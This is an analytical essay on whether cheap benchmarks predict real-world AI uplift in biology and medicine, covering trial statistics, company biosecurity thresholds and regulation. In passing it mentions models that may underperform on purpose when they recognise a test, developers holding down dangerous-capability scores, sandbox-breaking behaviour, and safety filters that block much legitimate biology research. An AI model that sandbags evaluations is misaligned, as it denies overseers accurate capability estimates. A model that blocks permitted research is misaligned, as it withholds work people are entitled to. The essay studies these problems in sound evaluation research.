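| Model's exam score | Public using the model | Largely unrelated | Bean and colleagues |
| Simulated patients | Real participants | Simulated patients did better | Bean and colleagues |
| Lung cancer AI on earlier samples | Silent evaluation | Close agreement | Campanella and colleagues |
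| Doctors reading notes | Doctors who saw the patients | Clear gain against almost none | Abaluck and colleagues |
| Quality of clinicians' notes | Treatment failure | Clear gain, then none confirmed | Agweyu and colleagues |
| Model alone on biology questions | Novices using models | Novices usually scored lower | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices at a computer | Novices in a laboratory | Large gain, then none confirmed | Zhang and colleagues; Hong and colleagues |
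| Forecasts of the laboratory trial | The trial itself | Forecasters expected a doubling | Parry and colleagues |

In every row, the cheaper measure made AI look as useful as the costlier one did, or more useful. Overstating AI's usefulness gives false reassurance in medicine and raises false alarms in biology. The gaps vary too much for an evaluator to correct every cheap score by the same amount. In the British trial alone, the gap between the model's performance and its users' was several times wider for naming the illness than for choosing where to seek care.

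Some rows are also better evidence than others. Agweyu and colleagues took both measurements in the same trial, whereas the computer and laboratory studies had different novices, tasks and time limits. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that uplift estimates from such different studies "should not be compared directly", which is a good reason not to subtract one number from the other. The row for the computer and laboratory studies still gives some evidence that a gain at the computer does not guarantee one in the laboratory.

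Novices using models clearly beat the models alone on one of Zhang and colleagues' question sets, a hard general test called Humanity's Last Exam. The novices scored 27.8 percent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues credit the back-and-forth between person and model. But this exception is weak evidence, because a few participants had found questions from the test online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

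### Correlates of uplift

Vaccine researchers can wait to see how many volunteers fall ill, or they can measure antibodies in the blood soon after vaccination. They call an immune measurement that predicts protection a correlate of protection. *Evidence for antibody as a protective correlate for COVID-19 vaccines* (Earle, Ambrosino and colleagues, 2021) compared antibody levels with efficacy for seven vaccines.

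The reported antibody levels at first showed only a weak relationship with vaccine efficacy. *Scientific rationale for developing potent RBD-based vaccines targeting COVID-19* suggests that this was because the studies measured antibodies with different laboratory tests. Earle and colleagues then divided each vaccine's level by the level the same study reported in people who had recovered from COVID-19, and found a strong correlation with efficacy. *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging* put data from four studies with different methods on a common scale and found that they also agreed, though no single antibody level marks the point at which a person is protected.

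SecureBio proposes that evaluators look for "correlates of uplift" in the same way:

1. During an uplift trial, researchers record in detail how participants use the models.
2. They go through the records to find the advice that led people to succeed or fail.
3. They find or write test items on those points and give them to each model.
4. They check whether the differences between models on these items match the differences in uplift.

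The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also called for this kind of record-keeping. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial's DNA task did the first two steps for that task. It also found that 2026 models no longer give the same wrong advice, which is a rough version of the third step. Nobody appears to have published the fourth.

Earle and colleagues needed a common yardstick for the vaccine studies, and uplift trials lack one because each has its own tasks and control arm. Researchers could add one to the proposal by including the same older model in every trial and reporting each newer model's uplift relative to it.

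AI developers can also influence the results of proxy tests. SecureBio warns that a company could hold down its model's score on a test of a dangerous ability while the ability kept growing. Evaluators would therefore have to keep the test items private and replace them from time to time.

A reader who commented on SecureBio's essay raised the main objection, that the method needs many assumptions. To work out what a newer model would have changed, researchers must assume that the bad advice caused the failure, that the participant would have asked the newer model the same question, and that better advice would have led to success. The conversation would also take a different course after the first different answer, so the old records would soon stop being useful for predicting what happened next.

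The DNA task shows how much depends on these assumptions. In the model group, 31 of 77 people made choices that could not have worked, and 12 succeeded (16 percent). If a newer model had corrected all 31, and they had then succeeded as often as the people who chose well (41 percent), the group's success rate would have been about 32 percent. If only half of the 31 had followed the better advice, and 21 percent of those had succeeded, it would have been about 20 percent. The control group's rate was 18 percent, so the same records are compatible with a large uplift or almost none.

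Researchers could test the assumptions by using the items to predict the next trial's result and publishing the prediction before the trial starts. A correct prediction would be much better evidence than a good explanation of a finished trial.

### How many trials it would take

In an invented example, model A answers 40 percent of the new items correctly and raises the share of novices who finish a task by 5 percentage points, while model B answers 80 percent and raises it by 15. A straight line through these two results predicts an uplift of 10 percentage points for a model that scores 60 percent. But a straight line can be drawn through any two points, so the models' chess scores would have fitted the uplift figures just as well.

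Even with a few more trials, a test can appear to predict uplift by chance. If a test has no relation to uplift, the trial-level R-squared across n trials still averages 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three trials, 0.25 for five and 0.11 for ten. With three trials, the correlation would be 0.85 or stronger, in either direction, about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 0.2 percent for ten trials.

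Medical statisticians have a similar rule of thumb. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, gives ten trials as the minimum for the trial-level method. Its researchers had only two, so they grouped the hospitals by region into 28 units with a median of 170 patients and treated each unit as a small trial. Splitting a single uplift trial in this way would not help evaluators. The treatment's effect on the leukaemia marker could differ between regions, but a model has the same score on a question set wherever people use it. Every unit would therefore have the same test score, and evaluators could not fit a slope.

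Ten comparisons are a minimum. Buyse and colleagues describe a breast cancer analysis in which 12 trials were enough to show that a proxy was poor, with an R-squared interval of 0 to 0.25. In colorectal cancer, 22 trials still left a wide interval, from 0.24 to 0.68. One or two dozen varied comparisons therefore seem a realistic target for AI.

Researchers who have less data than this often claim too much. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a review, compared researchers' conclusions about a surrogate with the numbers they reported. The two did not match in 75 percent of the analyses based on a single trial, though there were only eight of these, and in 27 percent of those that pooled individual patients' data from several trials.

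Laboratory uplift research has produced far fewer than a dozen comparisons between proxy tests and laboratory results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its trial as the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology, and SecureBio considers it the only one so far that is large enough. Because its participants could choose among many models, the trial supplies only one data point for such a comparison. Medicine has more trials, but they tested different tools on different outcomes, from sepsis care to breast screening, so their results can't be combined on one plot.

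Biology has one advantage here, because researchers can let novices use a poor model on harmless tasks, whereas equipoise rules out giving patients a poor chatbot. Including poor models would provide the variety the method needs. Researchers could also compare several models in one trial. With the Active Site trial's 77 people per arm, five models and a control arm would take 462 participants. Even for a task that about 60 percent of people complete, the margin of error on each model's uplift would be about 15 percentage points, probably more than the difference between most pairs of models. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

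### Do the cheap tests agree with one another?

Evaluators who cannot run a dozen trials can at least check their proxy tests for convergent and discriminant validity, by seeing whether tests of the same ability agree with one another more than with tests of something else.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because formatting problems had distorted the rankings.

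Two benchmarks of the same ability usually ranked the models alike, but so did a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues could therefore learn little from the labels about how the tests differed. Among safety benchmarks, by contrast, pairs with the same label, such as two tests of bias, often had correlations that were near zero or negative.

How a test was scored often mattered more than its subject. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped tests only by whether a language model marked them, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

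One example is BBQ, a widely used test of bias. It might tell a model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy agreed more with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests.

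The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement does not prove a safety test is bad, since "safety" may cover several unrelated things. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could explain why reasoning and knowledge look so alike. They compared benchmarks only with each other, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that any of them predicts what happens when people use a model.

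Their result is still a reason for caution in biology, because three of the question sets that Zhang and colleagues used, including the Virology Capabilities Test, share one format, which asks for every correct statement in a list. Anyone who writes test questions as a correlate of uplift should use several formats.

General ability creates a further difficulty. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles using factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores. One factor explained 72 percent of the variation that the puzzles shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concluded that the apparent general ability was largely a stand-in for model size.

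He then built a model in which size affects several abilities and scores rise along a curve. This model produced three main factors instead of one, and they explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, so the change seems to come mostly from the curve. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen puzzles somewhat better than an earlier method did, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.64). Like Desai and colleagues, he did not test any outcome outside the benchmarks.

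The thesis shows how easily a correlate of uplift could mislead. If larger models do better on nearly everything, almost any test will track uplift across models of increasing size. One of Kearns's 19 puzzle sets is about sports, and a test like that might predict laboratory uplift nearly as well as items written for the purpose. But it would fail for a model with uneven abilities. Chan and colleagues describe developers who leave hazardous material out of the training data or try to make a model unlearn it. Such a model could do very well on general tests and be of little use to an attacker. Evaluators should therefore check that their items predict uplift better than an unrelated benchmark does.

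### Trials of models that no longer matter

Uplift trials go out of date quickly. According to Luca Righetti of METR, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The trial's results did not appear until February 2026.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some had trouble keeping the model fixed during a study. One described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, while the researchers were still designing their experiment, and they could no longer get the earlier version. Another pointed out that a benchmark can be run again on a new model, whereas a trial needs a new group of participants.

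Study participants change as well as the models. A study repeated six months later would recruit people with more practice at using AI. The control group also does better as AI spreads into everyday tools, so a series of trials can miss a gradual rise in what novices can do. Suppose each new model raises novices' success by a fifth over their existing tools, which soon include the previous model. After five rounds, success would be about 2.5 times as high as at the start, though the ratio in each trial would be only 1.2. Researchers can detect the cumulative rise by also comparing each model with a fixed, older set of tools.

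Paskov and colleagues conducted their interviews in mid-2025, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may have missed some of what companies know. One solution from the interviews is for developers to keep exact versions of their models available to researchers for the length of a study. Keeping those versions would also provide the older models needed for a trial-level comparison.

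Another reader of SecureBio's essay observed that if one model gives dangerous help, a more capable successor presumably does too, and the question becomes whether its safeguards work. A finding of no uplift goes out of date faster, because a more capable model may provide uplift where an earlier one did not. The Active Site result was a finding of no uplift, so it becomes less informative about current models with each release.

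### Two trials a year

Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule from model releases, perhaps two a year, because AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, too little time for a trial that lasts many weeks. Companies would still run benchmarks on each new model, and each trial would show whether the benchmarks could still be trusted. If risk needed closer monitoring, he suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

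Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. He calls this comparable to the costs of two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (about $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). SecureBio sees a "cost cliff" between tests and trials, because evaluators can cheaply run an existing benchmark on each new model. He replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones.

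By Righetti's figures, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, as much as nine or ten tests like the Virology Capabilities Test. Nobody replaces that test nine or ten times a year, so SecureBio is right that benchmarks are cheaper to maintain. But $3.8 million is a small sum for the companies concerned, and he suggests they could pool the money. He thinks the shortage of skilled staff is the greater obstacle, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

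Even with two trials a year, validating a cheap test would be slow. If each trial included one new model, researchers would need five years to make ten comparisons, and by then models would probably have saturated the cheap test. Including several models in each trial would shorten the wait but require many more participants.

Righetti's proposal also works only if a company can at least partly reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model gives more help than the benchmarks suggested, the company can tighten the safeguards, and he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He accepts that this fails if the company cannot roll the release back, if the danger in the meantime is too great, or if the next trial is too far off. A company that lets people download a model's weights, as Reflection AI does with Beam, cannot add safeguards to existing copies.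 Even a company that keeps its model on its own servers cannot take back advice the model gave before the trial results came in.

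## Deciding when no proxy has been validated

An AI company has to choose safeguards for a new model using proxy tests that no one has validated. People who disagree about these decisions often agree on what the studies found. They mostly disagree about what to assume until there is better evidence and who should have to provide it.

### What a null result is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators estimate a 10 percent chance that a new model gives novices material uplift. They run a trial with a 5 percent false positive rate, and it finds no significant difference.

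Suppose 100 of 1,000 models like this one give material uplift. A trial with a 30 percent chance of detecting real uplift will miss 70 of those 100, and it will also find nothing for 855 of the 900 harmless models. Dangerous models therefore account for 70 of the 925 null results, so a null result reduces the probability of uplift from 10 percent to only about 7.6 percent. If the trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting uplift, it misses only ten dangerous models, and a null result reduces the probability to about 1.2 percent (10 of 865). The Active Site trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a null result from it would reduce a 10 percent probability of such an effect to about 7 percent.

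Whether 7.6 percent is low enough depends on how large the harm would be. Safeguards are worth having if the probability of uplift, multiplied by the harm they would prevent if there is uplift, exceeds their cost.

| Harm prevented if the model gives uplift | Safeguards worthwhile above | Before the trial (10%) | After a weak trial (7.6%) | After a strong trial (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times the cost of safeguards | 8.3% | Yes | No | No |
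| 50 times | 2% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, a single null result could justify dropping the safeguards only if the trial had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting uplift, which no laboratory trial is likely to have. Nobody has measured the harm in the first column, which is an average that already allows for how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would fail.

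A weak trial also does little to settle an argument, because it can leave both sides' views almost unchanged. Someone who began at 50 percent would be at about 42 percent after the weak null result, and someone who began at 1 percent would be at 0.7 percent.

### When a company cannot rule the danger out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models, including filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related requests and controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It added them partly to test and refine them before they became essential, and said it might remove them if later tests were reassuring.

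Anthropic now calls this threshold CB-1. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. The company treated Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as having crossed CB-1.

The 2025 precaution has become a standing assumption. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as past CB-1 because it was more capable than predecessors it had "conservatively treated" the same way. The reasoning is sound, but it carries one unresolved doubt over to every more capable successor. Anthropic also reported new scores, including 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the expert average. It plans to retire a test of whether models can get around the screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that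 a good score means the designs would work.

For the higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic has to judge whether a model can do what scarce experts do. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The definition of CB-2 has changed as well. In April 2026 a model met the threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded many existing models would meet a literal reading of this and said it would probably revise the wording. By September a model had to be able to functionally substitute for one of a small number of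 world-leading specialists. The new definition may describe the danger better, since even a good literature search is significant help under the old one. But a company that redefines a threshold after its models have arguably met it invites suspicion, even if it gave notice.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it had few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that only experts catch. In one of its own exercises, which was less reassuring, five small teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to support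 a firm conclusion. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the decision, notes that most of Anthropic's case rests on such human-run exercises, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. This is a good question, because without a figure set beforehand, each small improvement can look too small to matter. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

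In practice, Anthropic has made the CB-2 verdict matter less by restricting access anyway. It judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but applied the same extra biology safeguards to both. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November model comes in two versions: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which has looser ones and is available by application to organisations doing beneficial biomedical research.

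These safeguards also block legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, although it blocks about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the smaller set of blocks protects the public as well as the larger one did, most of the earlier blocks stopped legitimate work without adding any protection.

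Safeguards may also fail to operate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biology filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months from May 2025. The filters still covered other users, so the gap doesn't refute the case for precaution, but it is a reason to assume that safeguards prevent less harm. A company that justifies a release by its safeguards should have to show that they were running.

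### The sceptics' case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that saying a model increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account, and they found neither. They reviewed four studies in which people used chatbots to plan or gather information. Three of these compared chatbots with the internet, and none of the three showed a statistically significant gain. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three, so they were not fully independent.

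Peppin and colleagues mainly object that researchers study access to information, an early step, and then draw conclusions about attacks. An attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and they found no empirical study that connected a chatbot's help with information to success at these later steps. They call for analysis of the whole chain and more attention to AI tools built for biology. They conclude that the danger lies in the future and that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss it. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that would bear the cost of new rules.

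The best objection to the sceptics' reading of the evidence is that the studies were too small to be reassuring. As the worked example shows, a null result from a weak trial barely changes the probability of danger. The evidence is also old, since the largest study tested GPT-4. In their 2026 review, Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift now exists but mainly affects work at a computer, while hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. This undermines the sceptics' claim about information but not their point about the laboratory.

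Their objection to precaution is harder to answer. The table gives clear advice only if the reader already knows which row applies, and that depends on how many people would attack, what would stop them and how much damage they would do. A company can justify any safeguard by assuming a large enough harm. Without a threat model, it also can't say which finding would let it relax its safeguards, and it may guard chatbots closely while more dangerous tools get little attention.

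The sceptics go too far if they expect the missing evidence to arrive before anyone acts, because no experiment can cover the whole chain and the historical record is too sparse to make up for that. They can reasonably demand an explicit argument for each step, with the uncertain ones marked, and stronger support for more burdensome precautions than for less burdensome ones. Ho and Berg reasoned in much this way when they backed Anthropic's protections in 2025.

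### Agreeing on a harder test in advance

Luca Righetti set out another approach in a 2024 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, before he helped lead the Active Site trial. He observed that whenever a model passes a dangerous-capability test, critics can say the test was too easy, and evaluators write a harder one. He warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. This is roughly what has happened with question sets in biology.

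He proposed working backwards from a test that would convince nearly everyone. In his example, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in three months, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and they would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills on their own. If the people with AI did much better, he could imagine experts agreeing that companies should bear large costs to control the risk. If that test proved impractical or unethical, he still wanted people to agree beforehand on some test hard enough that a positive result would justify action.

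The Active Site trial was easier than Righetti's ideal test because it supplied the equipment and set the tasks separately. A null result from the trial is therefore stronger evidence than one from the ideal test would be, and a positive result would have been weaker evidence.

Agreeing in advance on how to interpret results deals with the sceptics' suspicion that evaluators will treat any result as a warning, and with thezvi's complaint that nobody knows which number matters. But someone still has to choose the number. Righetti asks whether 5 percent of novices succeeding would justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50 percent. A commenter on his post asked what to do if both the group with AI and the group without it succeed. In that case the danger is serious but AI is not adding to it, so safeguards on models would be the wrong remedy.

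Advocates of precaution reply that a company has to do something while researchers prepare the test. Righetti's proposal should not be read as a reason to release models freely until one of them passes. A very hard test is a good basis for imposing burdensome measures but a poor one for omitting easy ones, because a model could fail it and still be dangerous to release without safeguards.

The same trial can provide enough evidence for one decision but not for the other. In the example with a 10 percent starting probability, a positive result from the strong trial raises the probability of uplift to 67 percent. That is enough to keep filters on, but a government might hesitate to halt a company's work when there is a one in three chance that the result is a false positive. If researchers cut the false-positive rate from 5 to 0.5 percent and kept the same power, a positive result would raise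 the probability to 95 percent, but the trial would need about 60 percent more participants.

### A common threshold for every company

Companies have set their thresholds separately. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biology but treated the model as if it did. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, released a few months later, as below the company's own threshold. Outsiders can't tell how much of this difference comes from the models, the tests or the definitions.

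In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a minimum standard that would apply to all three companies. At the lower level the companies' definitions already resemble each other, as each describes substantial help to people of modest skill or resources with known weapons. At the higher level they diverge, and Google DeepMind has no equivalent. So the researchers looked for something measurable behind the lower definitions, using the formula:

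risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempted attacks per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm done by a successful one. If an attack needs several stages, P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If planning succeeds half the time and two later stages each succeed one time in ten, P is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues give no values for biology. Having several ways to complete a stage raises the chance of completing it. With two independent routes that each work one time in ten, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent.

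They infer that help with information matters little while the physical stages remain hard. Their formula supports this only in part. If a chatbot made planning certain to succeed, P would rise from 0.5 to 1 percent, and it would double however hard the other stages were. The risk would still be small in absolute terms, and better planning could not raise it further. But the increase would meet a company's threshold if that threshold were a doubling of risk.

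The approach worked better for cyberattacks, where evaluators can run a model against a complete simulated network and count how often its attacks succeed. For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that no such minimum can be set yet. They wanted a test that was unsaturated, was accepted across companies and covered the whole chain, and no existing test meets all three criteria. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two but covers only part of the chain. Anthropic's planning trials with experts come closest to covering the chain, but no other company runs them and outsiders can't repeat them.

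Those trials also show how unreliable a numerical threshold can be. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the twofold gain that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 was then judged slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and Anterola and colleagues think the whole series of results may be noise. They add that a model that recognises the trial as a test may underperform.

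One proposal is to ask experts to estimate AI's effect at each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and to combine the estimates by simulation. Stronger safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated gain exceeded an agreed level and the gain came from the physical stages. This would make disagreements visible, since critics could dispute a particular estimate instead of a company's overall impression. But the estimates would remain guesses, because biology has no equivalent of the records of real intrusions that can correct a bad estimate in cybersecurity.

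How large a harm must be to count as catastrophic is also unsettled. California's law on advanced AI counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people, while company thresholds mostly concern mass casualties. A model could be well below a company's threshold and still raise the risk of an event the law covers.

### Medicine puts the burden on the seller

Peppin and colleagues want those who warn of danger to provide the evidence, whereas medicine requires it from those who claim a benefit. The Animal Rule relaxed the kind of evidence required, but those claiming a benefit must still provide it. For clinical AI, however, the law often accepts proxies.

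US law treats most diagnostic software as a medical device. The maker of a moderate-risk device can usually sell it after showing the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For AI that reads scans, this often means testing accuracy on stored cases, without a trial of the software's effect on patients' health. Makers of the riskiest devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical data. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device, provided that, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its advice themselves. When the FDA authorises a device, it can also authorise a plan for future changes, so the maker need not apply again for each planned update.

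In the European Union, an independent body must generally assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The maker must present clinical evidence and keep collecting it once the product is on sale. The evidence can come from published studies or existing data, and the law normally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight to many of these products in August 2027 at the earliest.

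Both systems depend heavily on what the maker says the product is for. A company that says its software detects strokes must support that claim, but a company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claim largely avoids the process, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about chest pain. Because the burden of proof falls on makers who claim a benefit, some of the most widely used sources of AI health advice have to prove little.

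### The cost of waiting for proof

A strict rule against unproven tools can also lead to deaths. If the Chinese stroke system prevents as many new strokes as its trial suggests, some patients at every hospital that waits for a second trial will have strokes the system would have prevented. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have been spared.

An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. A million patients a year could benefit from a tool that will be out of date in three years. Doctors think there is a 60 percent chance that it saves one life per 1,000 patients and a 40 percent chance that it costs one. If hospitals adopt it at once, they can expect to save 600 − 400 = 200 lives a year, or 600 over three years. If they first run a small one-year trial that reliably gives the right answer, and adopt the tool only if it works, they can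 expect to save 0.6 × 1,000 × 2 = 1,200. With a two-year trial they can expect to save 600, the same as with immediate adoption, and with a longer trial they can expect to save fewer.

Here the trial is worth running only if it takes less than two-thirds of the tool's useful life. That limit is generous for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but it leaves about eight months for a language model that its developer will replace within a year, and many trials take longer than that. A rule designed for drugs can therefore be too slow for AI, as proponents of early adoption argue. Their argument is weaker if each new model resembles the last, because a trial's result then stays useful after the model it tested has been replaced.

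Hospitals can also avoid part of the loss by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of the patients during the trial. In the example, a two-year trial of this kind would save an expected 800 lives, 200 more than either adopting the tool at once or running the small trial. It would also enrol two million patients, enough to detect differences in rare outcomes that a trial the size of Penda's would miss.
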